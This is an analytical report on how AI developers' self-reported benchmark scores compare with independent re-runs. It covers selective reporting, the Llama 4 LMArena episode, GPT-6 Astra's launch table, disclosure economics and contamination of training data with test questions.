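Donahue carried out a much broader comparison as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research program (Donahue, *About This Project*, 2026). It covers 194 matched pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Self-reported scores exceed independent ones by 5.0 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.51 to 6.55 (SPAR, *Close, But How Close?*, 2026).

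Donahue combined three existing collections of scores and ran no tests. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 independent scores, and LLM Stats, a website that gathers published results, supplied 2,315 self-reported ones. Epoch's database added 353 scores, some of each kind. These nearly 7,700 scores produced only 194 pairs, mainly because most benchmarks appear in just one of the three collections.

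Deciding which scores belonged together was the difficult step, because each collection names models and tests differently. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that Donahue gave this job to a language model. It first grouped developer names, so that "DeepMind" and "Google" counted as one company. Then, for each company, it grouped the model names that seemed to refer to the same model and gave each match a confidence between 0 and 1. For any match below 0.85, Donahue ran the same prompt three more times with increasing randomness. If all three answers agreed, the pipeline kept the match; otherwise it rejected the match or set it aside for a person to check. Benchmark names went through the same process.

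Each pair then received a grade. Gold pairs have the same model, benchmark version and test method. In silver pairs, one of the three is uncertain. In bronze pairs, the test methods are known to differ. Donahue discarded pairs with different models or benchmarks, and flagged any gap more than three standard deviations from the average for its benchmark.

Matching names this way is quick, but three identical answers from one language model show only that the model is consistent, since it can repeat the same mistake. SPAR lists its reliance on a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a limitation. Checking whether test methods match is even harder. The settings were usually missing, so the language model had to infer whether the methods matched from whatever else the sources contained.

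The gaps vary widely. The confidence interval is about 3 points wide for 194 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, about twice the average gap. SPAR also notes that the distribution is skewed to the right, with some very large positive gaps. For example, the average would be 5.0 if nine pairs in ten had a gap of 2 points and the tenth had a gap of 32. Very large gaps would be expected when a pipeline pairs a model's reasoning version with its faster version, or a score achieved with tools with one achieved without them. An audit found 27 problems with the study's method. The most serious included a bias toward reasoning models in the choice of versions, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and arbitrary limits for outliers.

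The interval may also be too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, though several can come from the same model or benchmark. In the extreme case, where all pairs on the same benchmark had the same gap, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the interval would run from about −1 to 11 points.

Results by grade would be the best check on the 5.0-point average gap. If gold pairs also averaged about 5 points, it would be hard to attribute the gap to mismatched tests. If their average were closer to 1 point, most of the headline gap would come from how the pairs were matched. SPAR reports that the 194 pairs passed all three checks, which seems to describe the gold grade, but the headline average does not separate the grades.

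SPAR's pages are also inconsistent with each other. *How We Built This* gives MiMo-V2-Flash as an example of a matched pair, with a self-reported score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis. The caption describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, but the average is 5.0 points, 25 times larger. The results page counts 447 models and 291 benchmarks, while the project description counts 449 and 350. The most likely explanation is that Donahue updated some pages and not others. Both pages give the same average and number of pairs, but until someone reconciles the other figures, it is safer to treat the 5.0-point average as a rough estimate.

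### American and Chinese developers

Donahue found no significant difference in how much Chinese and American developers exaggerate. SPAR gives a p-value of 0.29 on the results page. Donahue gives 0.13 in the project description, from a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the gaps and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Both values are above 0.05, so neither shows a significant difference.

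That doesn't show that the two groups are equal. The gaps vary so much that even if the 194 pairs were split equally between the groups, a difference of up to about 3 points would go undetected. But Epoch's table gives no reason to suspect the Chinese companies in particular, since DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 have the two smallest gaps in it.

If the gaps are similar, they mostly cancel out in comparisons of American and Chinese models that use developers' own scores. Donahue's three estimates of the American lead range from 1.4% to 6.8%. Donahue attributes the smallest estimate to its exclusion of self-reported scores, but the largest comes from the Artificial Analysis index, which also consists of independent tests. The range must therefore have some other cause, such as the choice and weighting of the benchmarks.

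### Disagreement between any two reporters

The EvalEval Coalition used its *Evaluation Cards* database to check how often any two organizations disagree about a model, whether or not one of them is the developer. For 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark, only one organization has reported a result. Among the rest, the Coalition flagged results that differed by more than 5% of the benchmark's scale, which is 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. It gives two figures for how often this happened, 7.2% and 51.9%.

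The 7.2% and 51.9% figures have different denominators. The database has 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, and about 900 of them (1.8%) have more than one reporter. The 7.2% is a share of those 900, so about 65 combinations contain a disagreement. The 51.9% is 94 out of 181 groups, where a group contains scores from several organizations for the same model, on the same part of the same benchmark, under the same scoring rule. One combination can include several groups, so 65 combinations can contain 94 disagreements. The 181 groups cover at most 181 combinations, so at least four fifths of the 900 seem to have had no scores that the Coalition could compare directly. Those combinations still count in the denominator of the 7.2%, apparently as if their reporters agreed.

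The 51.9% figure is the better measure of how often two organizations disagree when they measure the same thing. Readers can still infer little from it about whether developers inflate their scores, because both organizations may be independent. Only 180 combinations have a score from the developer and one from an outsider. In the Coalition's own example of a large disagreement, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither organization made the model. Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so they may well have tested different models under one name. The Coalition acknowledges that errors in its name matching could create false disagreements.

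The measure also doesn't show whether a developer reported too high or too low a score, because it subtracts the lowest score in a group from the highest. GPT-5's results on MATH-500 range from 84.7% on LLM Stats, which mostly collects developers' figures, to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. If the lower score was OpenAI's, the reporting gap was −14 points.

The 5% limit also does not allow for chance. On a 30-question mathematics test, for example, a model might have a 50% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and always get the same result on the other 20. Two runs under identical conditions would differ by at least two questions, or 6.7 percentage points, about half the time, and the Coalition would flag each of those differences as a disagreement. A group with more reporters is also more likely to include an unusually high or low score.

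Some apparent agreement may be equally uninformative. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found that 22 took some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports. If a database recorded a copied score as a second measurement, two organizations would appear to agree perfectly when only one had run the test.

### Government re-runs

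The US government's testing center, then called CAISI, has published a few narrower but much better controlled comparisons. Its late 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking gave the center's own scores without the developer's (CAISI, 2025). Its 2026 reports discuss both its own scores and the developers'.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by downloading the weights and running the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI (2026) states that it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It ran a compressed version of the model but still matched Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

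These results show that an outsider can reproduce the developers' scores by following their instructions. They are weaker evidence of how often developers exaggerate. CAISI repeated these tests to check that it had set the models up correctly, so it would presumably have taken a low score as a sign of its own mistake and tried to fix it. CAISI also doesn't report the size of the remaining gaps. Its standard error on GPQA Diamond was about 2 points for both models, so the results don't rule out gaps like those in Epoch's table.

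CAISI nevertheless judged DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind the leading American models than DeepSeek's results suggest. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI's tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's own scores show that the disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark, all scores from CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
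|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
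| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

On the first six tests, the two models are about equal on average. On the last three, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by 14 to 17 points, and none of those three appeared in DeepSeek's technical report. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are also not public, which makes contamination less likely. DeepSeek's report could mislead readers about how good the model is even if every score in it is accurate.

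CAISI's estimate also depends on its choices. To combine the tests, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model is more likely to succeed the more its ability exceeds the difficulty. It gives five subject areas equal weight, so the single set of puzzles counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. Another reasonable weighting would put DeepSeek closer to the leading models. But CAISI fixed its list of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which a Chinese model did badly.

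The report on GLM-5.2 compares some claims by its developer, Z.ai, with CAISI's findings. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for coding when it came out, but found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points. Z.ai had published no results for the other three areas that CAISI examined: hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse.

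For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, which asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. CAISI found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. An outside evaluator who didn't know about it would have measured a gap at least as large as Donahue's average, even if Z.ai had done nothing wrong.

### Why the estimates disagree

GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat because multiple-choice questions need hardly any software and there is little dispute about the right answers. Epoch's small gaps may therefore be due as much to the benchmark as to the developers. On tests of agents, changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 10 points, so larger gaps are likely even when everyone reports honestly.

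Independent testers also disagree with each other on such tests. CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, while Vals AI's leaderboard lists a model of the same name at above 96%. Vals may have tested a later version, but CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suspects that its prompt, its harness and its limits on how much text a model may use lower the scores. The difference between CAISI's score and DeepSeek's own would therefore reflect CAISI's test setup as well as any exaggeration by DeepSeek.

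Mistakes in running a test also tend to make independent scores lower than self-reported ones. A lost request, a badly formatted answer or a missing setting usually lowers a score. Developers know their own models and have a strong incentive to fix such faults, while an outsider who tests hundreds of models will miss some. For example, scores rose when Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench setup. A few mistakes raise scores, such as leaving the solutions where the model can find them, but they seem to be less common. Honest developers and imperfect outsiders would therefore produce an average gap of a few points. The gap would suggest exaggeration only if it persisted after the outsider had copied the developer's settings.

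All of these studies can compare scores only where both a self-reported and an independent score exist, and those pairs are not a random sample. Epoch AI runs about ten benchmarks itself and relies on outside leaderboards or developers' reports for the rest. Some of the tests it runs, such as a set of chess puzzles, rarely appear in launch posts, so they produce few pairs. *The novelty exposed* found that only 8 of the 40 technical reports included any third-party evaluation.

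Pairs of self-reported and independent scores are scarcest where the two are likely to differ most. In the EvalEval Coalition's database, developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The database also misses some independent scores. It lists OpenAI as the only source of a FrontierMath result for GPT-5, although Epoch runs FrontierMath itself. The true share of results with a single reporter is therefore probably somewhat below 98.2%, though still very high.

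The gap tends to be smaller when the evaluator's settings match the developer's more closely. CAISI reproduced two developers' scores with their recommended settings, ARC Prize came within a point of OpenAI's claim for Astra once it used OpenAI's memory features, and Donahue's loosely matched collection has the largest average gap. This suggests that differences in method account for much of the 5-point gap. But the evidence is limited because the close matches come mostly from question-and-answer tests, where gaps would be small anyway. To separate the two explanations, an outsider would have to rerun a range of agent benchmarks in the developers' own harnesses and average at least as many runs as the developers did.

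## Selective reporting and the incentives behind it

Selective reporting means choosing which tests, model versions, runs or comparisons to publish based on their results. The published scores as a group can then make a model look better than it is, even if each one is accurate. Rerunning the published tests can confirm those scores without revealing which results the developer left out.

A developer reports selectively when it sees a less flattering result and leaves it out on purpose. This differs from error, which is not deliberate, and from fabrication, which means publishing a score that no run produced. Selective reporting is harder to distinguish from a defensible choice of settings, which the developer discloses and would have made whatever the result. OpenAI's two memory settings for ARC-AGI-3 are a borderline case because OpenAI disclosed them but might never have examined the harness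 if GPT-5.6 Sol had scored well without them.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer reported selectively, because they don't know which tests it ran. DeepSeek, for example, published no PortBench score for V4 Pro, but it probably had none to withhold, because the test isn't public.

### Choosing the benchmarks

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) is the largest study of which benchmarks developers advertise. The researchers read the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025 and recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned. They left out system cards and technical papers because they wanted to study what developers tell the general public. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

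Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers picked their benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time, so a buyer often can't compare two models from their launch posts alone.

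Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that featured it presented it as a coding test. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had written 36 of the benchmarks themselves, wholly or in part, and 19 of those came out in 2025. OpenAI featured 10 of its own.

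None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety. OpenAI now reports alignment results, with six rows of them in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, but only one row includes a model from another company.

These findings show that developers have plenty of room to choose which results to report, but not that they drop bad ones, because the dataset has no record of tests that a developer ran and didn't publish. Developers also report different benchmarks for innocent reasons. They stop using a benchmark when every good model gets nearly full marks, an image test doesn't apply to a model that can't process images, and a March launch can't include a benchmark published the following October.

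When one model's lead over another depends on a few tasks, a developer can change which model comes out ahead by choosing the tasks. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of top-20 models from ten public leaderboards in several areas of machine learning. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average led by more than a trivial amount, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would keep its lead no matter which tasks were removed, up to a fifth of the total. In over half of the pairs, the leading model failed at least one of these checks.

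### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's table and on an outside index

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and supported the claim with a 40-row table of results. Astra comes first or ties for first in 35 rows, but 13 of the 40 include no model from another developer. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest competitor in the table by Artificial Analysis's ranking, has a score in only 17 rows and beats Astra in two of them.

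One of those two is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for which an outsider chose the tests. Astra scored 61.2, only 0.3 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked fourth among the six models in OpenAI's table. TNW reported that Astra also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but OpenAI's table includes no Meta models. In its first summary, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis described Astra's performance on the index as similar to Sol's, at a higher price.

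Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in the following week, and Astra's position improved each time.

| Index version | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 | Weight of tests with private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (at launch, September 3) | 0.3 | −4.5 | 20% |
| 4.2 (September 4) | 4 | behind | 40% |
| 4.3 (by September 9) | 6 | 0 | 45% |

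In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and added two tests of professional work. In version 4.3, it moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on the new edition. The test carries a tenth of the total weight, so if the index is a simple weighted average, the test accounts for about 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead. Artificial Analysis also replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. TNW had reported that Astra did worse than Sol at banking support, but Astra came first on AutomationBench-AA.

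There is no sign that Artificial Analysis made these changes to help OpenAI. It had planned a major revision for months, and private test sets are harder for any developer to prepare for. But the finding that Astra was level with its predecessor held for only one version of the index. An independent index also depends on someone's choice of benchmarks, but that person has less to gain from a particular model winning.

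OpenAI also deserves some credit for including the index score in its own table, which showed that Astra's score had barely changed and that three Claude models were ahead. A company determined to hide poor results would have left that row out.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Developers can also choose which version of a model to test. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which immediately ranked second on LMArena's chatbot leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality".

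In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and tightened its policy. TNW reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results.

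Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that the Maverick entry was part of a wider practice. LMArena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and see the scores privately. Singh and colleagues sampled votes between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories.

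Testing many variants and publishing the best score gives a developer an advantage even if the variants are equally good. "The Leaderboard Illusion" demonstrated this by submitting two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

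Private testing also gives developers data, because LMArena shares users' conversations with the developers whose models took part. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In one of the study's experiments, a model trained on a mixture containing 70% LMArena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, against 23.5% for a version trained without LMArena data. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this benchmark has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real users would vote.

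Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, as they disclosed in the paper. LMArena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. It also said that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

### The best of 27 equal variants

LMArena and its critics disagreed most about how much a developer gains by testing many variants. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their scores would still have differed slightly because a different sample of users voted on each one. A single score has about a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard errors above the variant's true level. With 27 scores, the chance that at least one is that high is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or roughly 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be 2.0 standard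 errors too high.

The size of this bonus in leaderboard points depends on how many votes each variant gets. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of around 11. A standard error of 5 would require many more votes.

| Equal variants tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Bonus if the standard error is 5 points | Bonus if it is 11 points |
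|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

LMArena calculated a bonus of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which matches the third column. Singh and colleagues got much larger figures from a simulation, but their paper reports them inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce with a few thousand votes, so the simulated variants must also have differed in real quality.

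A developer should pick a variant that really is better, as LMArena pointed out, provided that customers get the same variant. The two identical copies don't show a large effect either. Their scores differed by 17 points, which is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of 11.

A bonus of 10 or 20 points also corresponds to a small difference in quality. On LMArena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of direct comparisons, and a model with a 10-point lead 51.4%. But scores on the leaderboard are so close that 10 points can move a model several places.

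The bonus shrinks after release because only the earlier votes were lucky. If a variant starts with 3,000 votes and 10 points of luck, and LMArena pools all its votes, the luck falls to 5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 27,000. This may not matter much to a company seeking publicity, since most press coverage comes at launch. Investment firms do something similar when they try out several funds privately and sell only the successful ones.

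LMArena also argued that developers could not just report their highest score, because it published a score only for the model they released. Willison replied that this missed the main problem. A developer could still test dozens of variants, release the one that scored best and keep the other scores secret, which gave developers a reason to build models for the leaderboard.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. The April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the listing until it has tested the public version. Arena also marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

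Arena rejected the more far-reaching proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Arena's more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. The new rules would probably have caught Meta's special version of Maverick, but they would still allow the best-of-27 strategy.

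### Choosing runs and rivals

A developer can similarly raise its reported score by running one model several times and publishing the best result. In the earlier example of a 198-question test, a single run had 1.6 points of noise from the model's varying answers. Publishing the better of two runs would add 0.9 points on average, and the best of ten would add 2.5. The average gap in Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores was 1.1 points, so that comparison doesn't rule out that some developers published the better of two runs.

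OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort level had a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's six runs with the Provider Adapter averaged 98.3%, and OpenAI published the best of them, 99.9%. TNW reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, Astra's score at maximum effort. The rule was public and the difference was small, but 99.9% was not a typical result.

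TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, reacting to edits OpenAI had made to its published scores. They use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more charitable, saying that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Both explanations fit the edits, and only OpenAI's internal records could settle which is right.

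The scores a developer reports for competing or older models can matter as much as its own. In the ARC-AGI-3 row of its table, OpenAI put Astra's score with the memory settings next to Sol's and Claude Opus 5's scores without them, and its footnote covers only Astra's run. On a hacking test built from recent flaws in the Chrome browser, the table gives Astra 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold improvement. According to another footnote, Sol's score was low because the test stopped it after 300 turns, and it reached 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that higher figure.

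Blank cells in a results table can have a similar effect. OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but its table has no Fable 5.1 score for Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. TNW's figures put Fable 5.1 first on that index with 70, ahead of Astra's 67. OpenAI may have finished the table before the score was available. The table still shows Opus 5 ahead of Astra, at 68.1.

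Some blanks in comparison tables have better explanations than selective reporting. OpenAI left the two Fable models out of three scientific tests because those models refuse most of the questions. When it ran Claude models itself on a medical benchmark, it described the grading method in a footnote. Experts can use such notes to correct for differences in how the models were tested, although most readers will only see the table.

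### Silence about poor results

Omitting a poor result is the hardest form of selective reporting to detect. The Astra launch post may be an example. It promises a "step change in professional work" but gives no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own set of tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran an adapted version of the test and found that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol, on a scale similar to LMArena's. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower simply because it did less work.

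OpenAI may have left GDPval out of the launch post because of a bad score, or because the company had stopped using the test. OpenAI did include some bad news in the post, reporting that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, an unwelcome finding for a company that relies on such monitoring for safety. Without a list of the tests OpenAI ran, outsiders can't tell why GDPval is missing.

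### The incentive to select

The argument that developers have an incentive to report selectively rests on three premises. The first is that good scores bring in customers, staff and investment. VentureBeat notes that software developers and corporate buyers closely watch Artificial Analysis's rankings, and that AI companies have long used benchmark scores in their marketing. This shows that companies consider scores useful, but not how many sales or recruits an extra point brings. Large customers can also try several models on their own work before they buy, so the premise is probably strongest for investors, journalists and small customers, who have less opportunity to do so.

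The second premise is that outsiders rarely check. The EvalEval Coalition's finding that most scores have only one source supports this, but it overstates a developer's chance of avoiding a check, because outsiders concentrate on famous models and popular tests. However, a developer's internal benchmarks are almost impossible for outsiders to check, and outsiders have nothing to rerun when a developer omits a result.

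The third premise is that developers lose little when they are caught. After the Llama 4 affair, Meta received a public rebuke and a lot of bad press, but it stayed on the leaderboard. By September 2026 it ranked third among developers on version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis's index. The affair may have lost it customers or researchers, but nobody outside the company can easily measure that. If a developer enters a different model from the one it releases, Arena currently removes the entry until a new test, which mostly returns the developer to where it would have been anyway.

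A developer that cares only about money profits from leaving out a bad result if the gain is larger than the chance of discovery multiplied by the money it would lose if discovered. If the chance is 5%, the loss has to be at least 20 times the gain to deter the developer.

A common reply is that reputation keeps companies honest, because they sell new models every few months to many of the same customers, and misleading people about one model would make the next harder to sell. Some evidence supports this. The self-reported scores that Epoch AI checked were only about a point too high on average, and OpenAI published an index on which Astra did poorly, perhaps because it expected customers to look the index up anyway.

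Concern for their reputation gives developers a good reason not to publish false scores, but much less reason to disclose all their real ones. Reputation works best when customers can see that a company has misled them. Anyone with an account can rerun GPQA Diamond, so publishing a false score on it is risky, while withholding a score from an internal test carries almost no such risk. The discovery also has to come in time to affect sales. OpenAI launched Astra in early September and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so a correction that took three months would have concerned an old model. And if customers believe that every developer selects its results, they have little reason to punish any one of them.

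### Why readers don't treat silence as bad news

A stronger objection from economic theory is that sellers can't gain by hiding bad news if buyers think carefully about what silence means. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued this independently in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose that models' scores on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer can publish its true score or say nothing. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Developers above 25 would then publish too, lowering the estimate to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing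 to gain from publishing. Developers would publish without a law or auditor requiring it, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

This works only if buyers know that the developer has a result, and with AI benchmarks they usually don't. Ronald Dye analyzed this problem in his 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers think there is a one-in-four chance that a developer never ran the test. In equilibrium, every developer with a score below 33 stays silent, and buyers treat silence as a score of 33. Of 100 developers, the 25 that never ran the test would have scored 50 on average, and a third of the other 75 scored below 33, with an average of about 17. The average for all 50 silent developers is therefore 33, so those with lower scores benefit because buyers can't tell them from developers that never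 ran the test.

Leaving out a score is safer when the developer is less likely to have run the test. If the chance that it ran the test is 36%, buyers treat a missing score as a 44, not much worse than the average of 50. With 231 benchmarks in use in 2025, most of them featured by only one company, readers have little reason to assume a missing score is bad. The theory that buyers read silence as bad news works better for the few tests people expect to see. A leading developer that left out GPQA Diamond while it was still a standard test would have invited questions.

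Buyers also need to notice which results are missing. Someone reading 40 rows of results is unlikely to think about the 200 benchmarks that aren't there, and journalists covering the launch usually repeat the scores they are given.

The basic theory also assumes that sellers can't lie and that publishing is free. But developers can make a score look better without lying, by changing the harness or reporting the best of several runs, so even a published score doesn't fully reveal how good the model is. Running a test can also be expensive, as it was for ARC Prize with Astra, and a small developer may skip such a test because it can't afford it, not because it has a bad result to hide.

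Buyers would also have to agree on what makes a model better, but some want one that writes code and others want one that rarely makes things up. When a developer leaves out a poor coding score, buyers can't tell whether it did so because it is selling to hospitals or because the score was embarrassing.

Developers could make missing results more informative by listing the tests they plan to run before running them. Readers would then know that a result exists, and its absence from the final table would count against the developer. Arena already does something like this for publicly available models. It announces that a model has entered testing, doesn't let the developer stop the test, and publishes the score at the end.

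## What a matching score does not prove

A score is reproducible if another tester using the same method gets about the same result. It is valid if it measures the ability people think it measures. A small reporting gap shows that a score is reproducible, but the score can still be far too high.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test, but its training data included the answers to 30 of them. If it remembers all 30 and solves 60% of the other 70, it scores 72%. An outsider who runs the same questions also gets 72%. The reporting gap is zero, but both scores are 12 points too high. Likewise, CAISI's successful re-runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond could not show whether the models had seen the questions in training. A grading flaw has a similar effect, because every tester who uses the same grader repeats the error.

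### Test questions in the training data

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model trained on an unusually large share of German text. The consortium reported that the model scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The consortium had also published its training data, and outsiders found rephrased GPQA questions in it, in English and German. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), they came from a dataset that was supposed to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but the website that hosts it labels its test questions "train" by default, so the consortium's software collected them.

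The developers had noticed nothing odd during training. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, and its scores on other tests improved by similar amounts.

After the discovery, the consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated every model's average, and reported that the ranking stayed the same. It also found test questions from three other benchmarks in the data, but it had not evaluated Soofi S on any of them. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, then tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the results. That is some reassurance, but Ellamind had a stake in the outcome. The correction also doesn't show how much of the 9.6-point lead came from the leaked questions. Finding out would require retraining the model without them.

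Nicolas Flores Herr, who worked on the project, argued that the case shows the value of openness, since outsiders found the mistake only because the data was public. Most developers don't take the risk of making their data public. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that only 9 of 30 models came with any information about how much test material was in their training data. A developer that makes the same mistake with secret data may never have to correct its scores.

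The consortium now checks its training data for runs of words that also appear in test questions. This check finds copies but can miss paraphrases, which were the problem in this case. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, another open model, for text with the same meaning as test questions. It found matches for more than three quarters of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Training on these near-copies also raised scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. A contaminated model may therefore have learned something real about one type of question, so it is hard to say how much of its score to discount.

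When the training data is secret, outsiders can look for traces of it in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and copied a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

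| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

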